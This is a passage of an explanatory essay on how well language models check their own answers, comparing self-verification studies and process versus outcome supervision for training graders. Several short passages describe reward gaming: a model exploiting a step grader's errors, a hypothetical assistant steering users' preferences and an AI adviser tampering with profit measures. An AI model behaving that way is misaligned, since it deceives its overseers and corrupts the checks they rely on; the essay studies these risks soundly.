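In the other model families too, only the largest models gained anything. The smaller models did produce correct grids. If the 7B model's correct grids were spread evenly over the puzzles, about 93% of the puzzles would have had at least one among the 128 attempts, and a perfect checker would have kept it. Even the 72B model's checks left about three wrong grids for every right one.

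This result surprised the researchers because Sudoku is formally much easier to check than to solve. On primary school maths problems, where the two tasks look closer in difficulty, most models did gain from checking. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that the models' training text probably included plenty of maths checking but little Sudoku checking. They admit to forming this explanation after seeing the results.

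It is plausible, though. Complexity theory describes how the work grows when a good method is carried out correctly. It doesn't guarantee that a particular model can read down nine columns of text without losing its place. The models were also base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and all are now old.

### Checking facts

The results were different for factual questions. Song and colleagues asked 3,610 of them, and filtering changed the accuracy of every Qwen-2 model by less than one percentage point, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. They argue that a model that never learned a fact can neither produce nor recognise it, so checking adds almost no information.

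Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could give the right answer themselves. This difference usually disappeared with more training.

The two findings are compatible. Davidson and colleagues gave the models answers to judge, whereas Song's group had each model judge its own answers. A model is likely to judge its own wrong answers plausible.

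The models also made false acceptances when the researchers changed an invented fact and trained them on the new version. They gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both it and the old one as correct. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve a problem, judge its answer in a separate query, and try again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. They used four tasks:

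- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to restack a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

Sudoku is itself a graph colouring problem. The cells are the points, the digits are the colours, and a link joins any two cells that share a row, column or block.

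| Task | False acceptances | False rejections | Solved with one answer | Solved with self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% |

In graph colouring, the two error rates added up to 102%, just over the 100% limit for a useful checker, so GPT-4's verdicts were slightly worse than random guessing. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing links that did not exist.

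In Blocksworld the error rates were much better, and self-checking helped. The formula from the previous section predicts a success rate of 75% instead of 55%, but it assumes that every fresh attempt has the same chance of success. Some of these problems were too hard for GPT-4, which solved only 68% even with a perfect checker and 15 attempts.

The Game of 24 result looks odd because self-checking didn't help even though the error rates add up to only 31%. The researchers measured those rates on 1,000 puzzles of all difficulties but tested the whole system on the 100 hardest, so the checks may have been less accurate on those. The difference between 5 and 3 puzzles out of 100 could also be due to chance.

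Stechly and colleagues doubted that the usual argument that checking an answer is easier than finding one applies to language models, because they think models mostly retrieve patterns similar to those in their training data. GPT-4's results on graph colouring fit that view. The Blocksworld gain and the largest models' gain on Sudoku suggest that a model can still be a useful checker on some tasks, however it does the checking.

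### Training a model to check

Poor checking may partly reflect a lack of practice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. They rewarded one version of each model for solving a problem and the other only for judging its own solutions correctly.

To train the second version, the researchers had the model write eight solutions to each problem and compared the final answers with an answer key. They then chose a batch with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not score well by always giving the same verdict. They tested both versions on solving problems from six maths benchmarks:

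| Parameters | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter answers. Training models to solve problems did not improve their ability to judge their own solutions to the same degree. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, with the 7B model reaching 40.3%.

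Yu and colleagues' tiny models also became better solvers after learning to check. One likely reason is that judging a maths solution often means working through the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards good problem-solving. Chen's group add that the trained models were better at noticing mistakes as they worked. When models had to continue from partial solutions with planted errors, those trained to check recovered more often than the others.

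The results cover only mathematics and models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models also judged complete solutions, so the experiment does not show how well they would judge individual steps.

A much smaller network that does only Sudoku can learn to check it extremely well. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* describes a solver with 800,000 parameters that repeatedly rules out candidates, guesses when it has to, and has a separate output for detecting dead ends. Its training included grids with wrong digits already filled in, so that it would learn to recognize impossible grids. It solved 99.999% of 422,786 very hard puzzles and gave a wrong answer only four times in 1.27 million attempts.

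The network's reliability did not extend far beyond the puzzle sizes it was trained on. The researchers trained another version on snowflake-shaped Sudokus with at most 36 cells. On puzzles one size larger, 0.7% of its answers were wrong, but on puzzles with up to 60 cells, 30.9% were wrong. The search kept finding wrong grids that the network accepted.

### Another model as the checker

A second model might avoid some of the mistakes a model makes when it judges its own work. Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes from the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families. When the model writing the answers stayed the same, a larger checker improved the results more. A stronger writer gained less from the same checker, which the researchers think is because its errors are harder to spot.

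Part of that decline is unavoidable, because a writer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points. But if the decline is also partly due to subtler errors, a checker's measured accuracy will overstate how well it can judge a stronger model. Having a small model check a larger one did not reliably help, and that arrangement would matter most for overseeing advanced AI.

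Chen and colleagues also had their models judge solutions written by a different model, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Parameters of the checker | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Random guessing would get 50%. Practice at checking made every model more accurate, so the skill carried over to another model's work. But at the largest size, practice at solving helped almost as much. The claim that learning to solve does not teach a model to check may therefore be weaker for larger models, or when a model checks solutions it did not write.

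### A program that reports the error

A program can check answers to these tasks without error, but people often assume its feedback does more than give a correct verdict. Stechly and colleagues tested how much the content of the feedback mattered. In some runs, a program told GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong. In others, it also described the first error or every error. In a final set, GPT-4 got no feedback, and the researchers repeated the original question until the program confirmed that an answer was correct or the attempts ran out.

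| Task | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told every error | No feedback, 15 attempts | No feedback, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

In three of the four tasks, asking the model again without feedback worked about as well as giving it any kind of feedback. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a program that could recognise a correct one. That conclusion understates the Blocksworld result, where the model solved 27 more problems out of 100 when told its first error than when told only that its answer was wrong. Knowing which move failed may be particularly useful in a plan, because the moves before it may be worth keeping.

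*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tried rule-by-rule feedback on a larger scale. The benchmark has 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including 15 Sudokus, and Waugh tested 51 models on it. In the simpler of two modes, a model had to give all its moves in a single answer, while in the other it could make moves, have a program check the board, and try again. The program named the broken rule, for example "Duplicate number in row", and showed where it was broken.

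GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the best result. On the same 84 puzzles, it solved 17 (20.2%) in a single answer and 47 (56.0%) with the tools. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved much less, from 24 puzzles to 28. Without extended thinking, it went from none to 9 on a smaller set of 30.

These gains show that the full setup helped GPT-5.2, but not how much of the help came from the feedback. With the tools, a model also got many more turns (a median of 29 across all models), saw the board again after every move, and could start over. If it stopped before solving the puzzle, an automatic message told it to keep going, which also revealed that the puzzle was unsolved. Long requests to GPT-5.2 often timed out, so splitting the work into shorter requests may also have let it finish puzzles it would otherwise have failed. Isolating the effect of the feedback would require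 a run with the same turns and tools but no error reports.

Orvalho and colleagues' Sudoku experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. GPT-5.5 finished about twice as many puzzles when it was also shown the conflicts. However, the researchers set the model to choose its most probable output each time, which may have encouraged it to repeat rejected digits. Showing it the conflicts could have been especially helpful for breaking that repetition.

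On Sudoku, GPT-5.2 solved only 5 of the 15 puzzles (33.3%) across both modes, the best score of any model. According to The Aggregate Digest, it solved three (20.0%) when it had to give a single answer. The tools therefore added two solved puzzles. The program's reports may have been less useful here than in other puzzles, because the program cannot detect a wrong digit that breaks no rule.

### Sudoku scores in late 2026

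Those scores are already out of date. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports results from October 2026 on 50 puzzles from the very hard 9×9 collection that had defeated every model tested in April. The models had to solve them by reasoning in text, without tools:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Grids returned that broke a row, column or block rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 50 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 of 50 | 3 |
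| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 of 50 | 12 |

In many of the other failures, the model gave no answer because it ran out of tokens or the request failed. On a smaller kind of Sudoku, with six digits and a snowflake-shaped grid, the three models solved 96% to 100% of the hard puzzles, usually with a few thousand tokens.

The 19 invalid grids matter more for the question of checking than the overall scores do. Reading through the 27 units would have exposed every one, yet the models gave them as final answers. Perhaps the models did not check, or checked badly, or detected the error but could not produce a better grid. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. A few other answers did not match the givens.

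Other results from 2026 suggest that models can now choose well among their own grids. In *DIVE*, GPT-5-nano solved 71.7% of the hard Sudokus it was given in one attempt, and 85.8% with a set of written instructions developed from its earlier successes and failures. When it used up to ten sets of instructions to produce different solutions and then picked the best one itself, it solved 96.0%. DeepSeek-v4-flash went from 84.3% with one set of instructions to 99.1% with several.

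Some of that gain may not come from checking. The model also considered which solutions agreed, and a simple vote among ordinary attempts had already raised GPT-5-nano's score from 71.7% to 86.5%. Still, a model that could not recognise a valid grid would have struggled to reach 96%, so not all small models now have the failure that Song's group found in them.

### When a model should write a program

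For an ordinary Sudoku, a model with access to a computer should write a program. This Python function carries out all 28 checks on a 9×9 grid, with 0 for an empty cell in the puzzle:

```python
def correct(grid, puzzle):
    rows = grid
    columns = [[row[c] for row in grid] for c in range(9)]
    blocks = [[grid[r + i][c + j] for i in range(3) for j in range(3)]
              for r in (0, 3, 6) for c in (0, 3, 6)]
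    digits = set(range(1, 10))
    units_pass = all(set(unit) == digits
                     for unit in rows + columns + blocks)
    givens_match = all(puzzle[r][c] in (0, grid[r][c])
                       for r in range(9) for c in range(9))
    return units_pass and givens_match
```

Someone who can read Python needs to check this function only once, and it can then be used for every 9×9 puzzle. A model can also write a solver, which is longer and easier to get wrong, but nobody has to trust the solver because the function above will reject any wrong grid. The exception is when the solver reports that a puzzle has no solution, because there is then no grid to check.

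When a model writes a program to check a Sudoku solution, the risk of error moves to how it translates the rules into code. If the model overlooks the rule that a solution must keep the givens, it may both leave that check out of the program and produce a grid that changes them, which the program will then accept. Testing the program on wrong answers chosen in advance, such as a valid grid from a different puzzle, helps catch this kind of error.

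Researchers have good reasons to forbid checking programs when they want to measure or train a model's own reasoning. Outside research, a model has to do the checking itself mainly when nobody can write down what makes an answer correct. In most real tasks, a program can check some criteria but not others. For example, it can add up the expenses in a tax return, but it can't tell from the figures alone whether a dinner was a business expense. Stechly and colleagues propose that real applications combine several partial checkers, each testing the criteria it can. This leaves fewer judgements to the model, though they may be the hardest ones.

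Puzzles are still useful for those judgements because they have answer keys that researchers can use to train a checker and count its mistakes. But a good score on puzzles shows only that a model can apply explicit rules. Deciding whether a witness is credible, or whether a medical study applies to a particular patient, depends on knowledge that Sudoku doesn't test.

### Are the errors rare enough?

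Whether the third premise holds for models depends on how reliable the checks must be for the task. Most of the checkers described here did better than chance, which can be enough to improve a model's answers, but relying on a long piece of reasoning requires far more reliable checks. In the previous section's 50-step example, a 90% chance of success required a false acceptance rate of about 1.7%. GPT-4's rate on Blocksworld was 18.6%, more than ten times as high. Fang and colleagues' paragraph-by-paragraph checks also missed far too many errors.

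Newer models are probably better checkers, but their Sudoku scores don't give their false acceptance rates, which have to be measured on wrong steps. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.7%, a tester would need to see the checker reject about 175 independent wrong steps without accepting any. The steps would also have to resemble the mistakes of the model being supervised, since a stronger model's errors may be harder to catch. A program can label as many puzzle steps as the tester needs, but for work that nobody can reliably judge, the tester first has to find 175 steps that are known to be wrong.

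## Training models on grades for each step

Developers can use checks to train a model as well as to filter its answers. They have the model attempt many problems, grade what it writes, and adjust its parameters to make output like the attempts with high grades more likely. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, while process supervision grades each step. A checker's mistakes then have lasting effects, because training rewards the wrong steps it accepts and discourages the correct steps it rejects.

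### One attempt, graded two ways

Suppose a model in training attempts the 4×4 puzzle and returns this grid:

```
puzzle       attempt
0 3 0 0      4 3 2 1
2 1 0 0      2 1 3 4
0 0 0 1      3 4 2 1
1 0 4 3      1 2 4 3
```

The model first correctly placed a 2 in the bottom row, then wrongly placed a 2 in row 1, column 3. Six of the seven digits it placed after that match the solution. The exception is the 1 at the end of row 1, which the model wrote because 1 was the only digit missing from the row.

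| Placement | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| First (right) | Wrong | Right |
| Second (wrong) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Third to ninth | Wrong | Usually no grade |

Graders often stop at the first error because it is unclear how to grade the steps after it. For example, the 4 in the top-left corner matches the solution, but the model placed it in a grid that could no longer be completed.

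Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. A single "wrong" for the whole solution doesn't distinguish the two bad placements from the seven good ones, so training makes all nine less likely. The position of the first error is more informative because it has ten possible values (nine placements, or no error), while the outcome has only two.

Over many attempts, outcome grades can still separate good placements from bad ones, because the wrong 2 appears only in failures and the right digits also appear in successes. GRPO, a common training method, relies on such comparisons. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it samples a group of answers to the same problem and computes an "advantage" for each:

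```
advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

If two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every token in an attempt more or less likely according to the attempt's advantage. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Step grades would still distinguish an attempt that failed at the second placement from one that failed at the eighth.

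### When a right answer rewards wrong steps

As in the earlier dice problem, wrong steps can lead to a right answer, and outcome supervision then rewards them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Someone goes out three times a day and changes face masks twice each time, and the question is how many masks they use every two days. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and doubled 6 to get the right answer, 12.

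Such solutions are more common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts examine solutions from twelve open models. Among the solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on primary school problems, 18.8% on competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets that include olympiad problems. The models are now old, and the researchers chose a balanced mixture of their solutions, so current models may have quite different rates.

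### A first comparison

Uesato's group at DeepMind tested both kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems. One version of their model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process supervision because it covers every step. A reward model, which is a second model trained to score solutions, then helped choose among 96 attempts at each problem. People checked the steps behind 200 right answers from each version.

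| The solver learned from | The reward model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Human step grades | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| The reward model's scores | Final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on final answers alone gave similar accuracy and needed far less human writing, but nearly three times as many of the right answers contained a wrong step. The human raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if we count only mistakes that both raters marked, and rises to 22.8% if we count mistakes that either rater marked. The 3.5% in the third row becomes 0.5% and 6.5% under the same two rules, so it remains the lower figure in both cases.

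The last row is surprising because neither model saw any human solutions or step grades in training, apart from a few examples in the prompt. Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome-trained reward model's scores agreed with human step grades 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not apply outside mathematics, because bad behaviour in other fields can help produce a good outcome.

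### 800,000 graded steps

Uesato's group had step grades for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step grades for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), covering 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Graders marked steps as positive, negative or neutral (correct but not advancing the solution), and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution.

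To use the graders' time well, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Smaller experiments suggested that selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

Lightman and colleagues used the human grades to train a process reward model, a language model that predicts the grade after each step of a solution. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps were right, which slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well.

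In the main test, a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each method chose one per problem. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model chose a right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

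Lightman's group had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of step grades. The group then used the large process reward model in place of human graders and trained smaller models on identical solutions. The models trained on step grades still did best. They also beat models trained on outcome grades that counted a solution as right only if every step passed, so right answers reached through faulty steps can't explain the whole difference. Lightman's group thinks Uesato's group found little difference in final answers because it had too few step grades.

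In these experiments, the researchers tested only how well a reward model selects solutions. They did not train the solver on the grades. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says that step grades favour reasoning that people can follow, but that it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

The process reward model also accepted some wrong solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice puts a random ball in Bob's bag, then Bob puts a random ball in hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution it accepted counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 and gave the answer as 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

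### Grading a step by finishing the solution

Human grades are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated grades automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model complete it eight times, and counted the step as good if at least one completion reached the known answer.

Training on step grades produced this way raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training on scores from an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

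These grades estimate the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is valid. In the Sudoku, no completion that keeps the wrong 2 can succeed, so the 2 correctly gets a bad grade. But a solver who guessed the correct 1 for that cell could get a good grade even if the stated reason was nonsense. In the earlier multiplication of 47 by 36, one completion might correct the claim that 47 × 6 is 272 and reach the right answer. The wrong line would then count as good.

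Suppose a step gets a good grade if at least one of eight completions from it succeeds, and each completion has a 10% chance of success. The step then gets a good grade with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The success rate could be this low because the step is valid but the rest of the problem is hard, or because the step is wrong and completions only sometimes repair it. These cases can't be distinguished from the completions alone, so a valid step would get a bad grade about 43% of the time and a wrong step would get a good one about 57% of the time.

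The method also takes a lot of computing, since grading all ten steps of a solution requires 80 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a version that uses less computing by searching only for the first error. It tests a step in the middle, then does the same in the half that should contain the error. For a wrong solution with 16 steps, that takes about four tests, provided that completions succeed from points before the error and fail from points after it.

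### How well models find the first error

Zheng's group built ProcessBench, the collection Fang and colleagues used for their paragraph checks, to measure this skill directly. It has 3,400 solutions, and for each one a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score, called F1, combines the share of flawed solutions where the model finds the first error (e) with the share of sound solutions it passes (c):

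```
F1 = 2ec / (e + c)
```

A model that located half of the errors and passed 90% of the sound solutions would score 64%, while one that approved every solution would score zero.

Even experts found the task difficult. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical training and gave them reference solutions, but discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, mainly because no three experts agreed, even with up to five checking each one. ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the most disputable steps.

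On this test, completion-based grades work much worse than human grades. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on human grades, another model's judgements and completions. The model trained on human grades did best despite having the least data, while the one trained on completions did worst despite having the most. *SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce the noise in completion-based grades.

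### Learning to grade steps from outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use no step labels. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, grades every step and then gives an overall verdict. Training rewards the model only when the overall verdict is correct. Finding a wrong step should help the model reach the right verdict, so reasoning that finds errors should earn more reward. Uesato's group saw a similar effect in 2022, when scores from a model trained on outcomes agreed with human step grades.

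With only 3,200 solutions for training, TIPS raised the F1 score of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 60.3% to 85.2%. Fan and colleagues give these scores for comparison:

| Model | Special training for grading | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | TIPS | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Completions and a model's judgements | 78.3% |
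| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | TIPS | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Completions, using *SCAN* | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step grades | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completions, using *Math-Shepherd* | 28.9% |

The comparison is from September 2026 and does not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The highest scorer was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. If its accuracy was the same on flawed and sound solutions, it was wrong on about one in eight solutions. A model that rejects a flawed solution but identifies the wrong step as the error gets no credit, so the score can understate how many flawed solutions it catches.

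Fan's group offer a mathematical reason why TIPS should work. They measure information in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and prove that:

```
information about the steps in the written reasoning
    ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning
    − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts
    − uncertainty about the outcome once every step's grade is known
```

If half of the solutions are right and the model cannot tell which at first glance, the first term is 1 bit. If its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, the second is 0.47 bits. If the step grades fully determine the outcome, the third is zero. Under these assumptions, the reasoning contains at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But the sentence "there is a mistake somewhere" could provide all of that information without locating the mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why TIPS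 gets better at finding the first error, and the evidence for that improvement comes from the experiments.

In one of those experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall verdicts improved quickly during training, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then got worse. After one round of training, TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's F1 by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning before grading, but by only 0.7 points when it gave the grades directly.

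The method helps less on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns. There, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. A failure in such a task may come from something the model never did, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Finding errors more accurately also did little to help the model choose correct answers. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking selected one of eight solutions to each maths problem, its choice was right 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% afterwards. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 78.1% of problems, so perfect selection would have raised accuracy by about five points.

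### Scoring claims against known facts

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program to grade a model's reasoning steps, a method called verifiable process supervision. They first train the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that the program can extract each claim and compare it with the truth. In chess, a claim might be that a move captures a pawn or gives Black an 87% chance of winning, and a chess engine supplies the reference values. They then reward the model for correct claims as well as for a good final move.

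When trained with rewards for the final move only, Qwen3-8B chose the best move 53.4% of the time, but it chose the move it had rated highest in only 72.1% of positions. Rewarding the claims too raised this consistency to 97.8%, while accuracy barely changed, at 53.6%. For a model based on Llama, consistency rose from 31.2% to 98.5%.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a very small model:

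| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic claims | Answers that match the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then outcome and claim rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The table in Kim and colleagues' paper shows that outcome rewards slightly improved the arithmetic, although they write in their summary that the rewards made it worse. Consistency clearly fell, with the final answer contradicting the reasoning before it more often.

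Verifiable process supervision needs a fixed format and a reliable way to check every claim. In chess, an engine could supply the best move, so the method is mainly useful for training a model to explain its choice. In word problems, a program that checks only the arithmetic would reward mistakes like the one about the runner in sixth place.

### The case against step grades

Outcome rewards have worked very well without step grades. Yang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and OpenAI's o1 as models that did well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against a key or run the code. Such rewards are easy enough to compute for huge numbers of attempts, which makes credit assignment less of a problem.

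Supporters of process supervision can reply that these tasks suit outcome rewards unusually well. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome rewards when a reliable and complete test of the result exists, and step grades otherwise. Kim's results suggest that outcome rewards can leave the written reasoning unreliable even when the answers are right, which matters if people will read it.

The cost of step labels is less of an objection than it was in 2023. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from the Lean proof checker to train a grader for proofs written in ordinary language, and TIPS needs no step labels at all. But human annotation still has advantages. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors on ProcessBench.

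Another objection is that the boundaries between steps are arbitrary. Some solutions in ProcessBench originally had a paragraph break after every short statement, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. Zheng's group had a model redraw the breaks, which made the steps more uniform but did not show how large a step should be. Training can also reward poor boundaries, since a model that earned a point for every right step could earn more by splitting one calculation into five. Scoring claims in a fixed format reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide which claims to count.

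A step can also be correct without making progress. Early in Lightman's project, people chose or wrote a good step before the model continued. Solutions often got "stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps", which were reasonable but came no closer to an answer. A model trained only to avoid wrong steps could learn to write solutions like these.

The most serious objection is that a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders bring back a weakness that exact answer checks had removed, and proposes checking steps with programs instead. Selecting from many solutions carries a similar risk. GPT-4 solved one of Lightman's problems in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two in 1,860. If a grader gave top marks to just 1% of the wrong solutions, about 19 of them could be chosen over the two correct ones. The process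 reward model still chose a correct solution to that problem, and on the easiest problems it stayed accurate as the number of solutions grew, while the outcome model got slightly worse. However, those tests did not train the solver to get high grades, and such training would make it more likely to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Models can game outcome rewards too. Uesato's group describe a hypothetical assistant that is rewarded for users' overall satisfaction and learns to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Judging each action separately would remove the reward for making users easier to satisfy later. This argument is about future systems, and the group's maths experiments did not test it.

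### Choosing a method

The best source of grades depends on what a program can check. Where it can check the answer, outcome rewards are the usual starting point. If the reasoning must also be reliable, developers can add rewards for claims that a program can check, and Kim's experiments suggest that this doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Where a program cannot check the steps but the outcomes are known, TIPS is a promising way to train a grader, though its results are much better in mathematics than in tasks that use tools. Completion-based grades also need known outcomes, and in Fan's comparison they did not improve Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ability to find errors.

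If a program can't check either the answer or the steps, the grades have to come from people or from models whose judgement people trust. Even with reference solutions to primary school problems, Uesato's two raters disagreed about many of the steps.

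## Whether checking steps helps people catch errors

Written steps give people more to check than a bare answer does, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers have tested both effects on human readers, with mixed results.

### The case for supervising steps

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small tasks, each of which someone can do while knowing little about the rest. Ought, a research lab that tested the idea, hoped people would eventually be able to spot-check an expert's complex argument without knowing the subject (Ought, 2020).

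Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* applies this to training AI systems. Ought wants people to be able to trust these systems the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers trusted it because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

Part of the argument is that some tasks have no outcome available to train on. People can't wait thirty years to learn whether a model's forecast was right, but they can judge its reasoning now. Systems can also game outcomes. For example, an AI business adviser trained on profits might learn to tamper with how the company measures them. Ought would instead train it on decisions that a supervisor, with help from AI tools, approves in advance.

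Ought concedes that training on outcomes can almost always improve a system on any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained that way replaced more structured ones.

OpenAI made a similar case in 2023, writing that process supervision trains a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans". Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI said process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because grading steps also led to more right answers. But its experiments did not train the solver on those grades, so it had not tested what a model trained that way would write. People can also endorse a wrong step if they miss the mistake.

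### One person per step

Ought tested factored cognition on claims about film reviews. An expert read a Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with a few subclaims backed by short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

Each participant saw only one step, like someone checking a single row of a Sudoku. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

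| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step per person | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments contained useful information, but the trial doesn't show that dividing them into more steps helped, because the results in the last two rows are so close. The figures also look better than they should, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each row. In the last row, a step passed only if even its most sceptical judges gave it at least about a one in four chance of being right. With a more ordinary rule, which ignored the lowest quarter of estimates and set the pass mark at 50%, only 59% of the verdicts were right. Participants disagreed so much about individual steps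 that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

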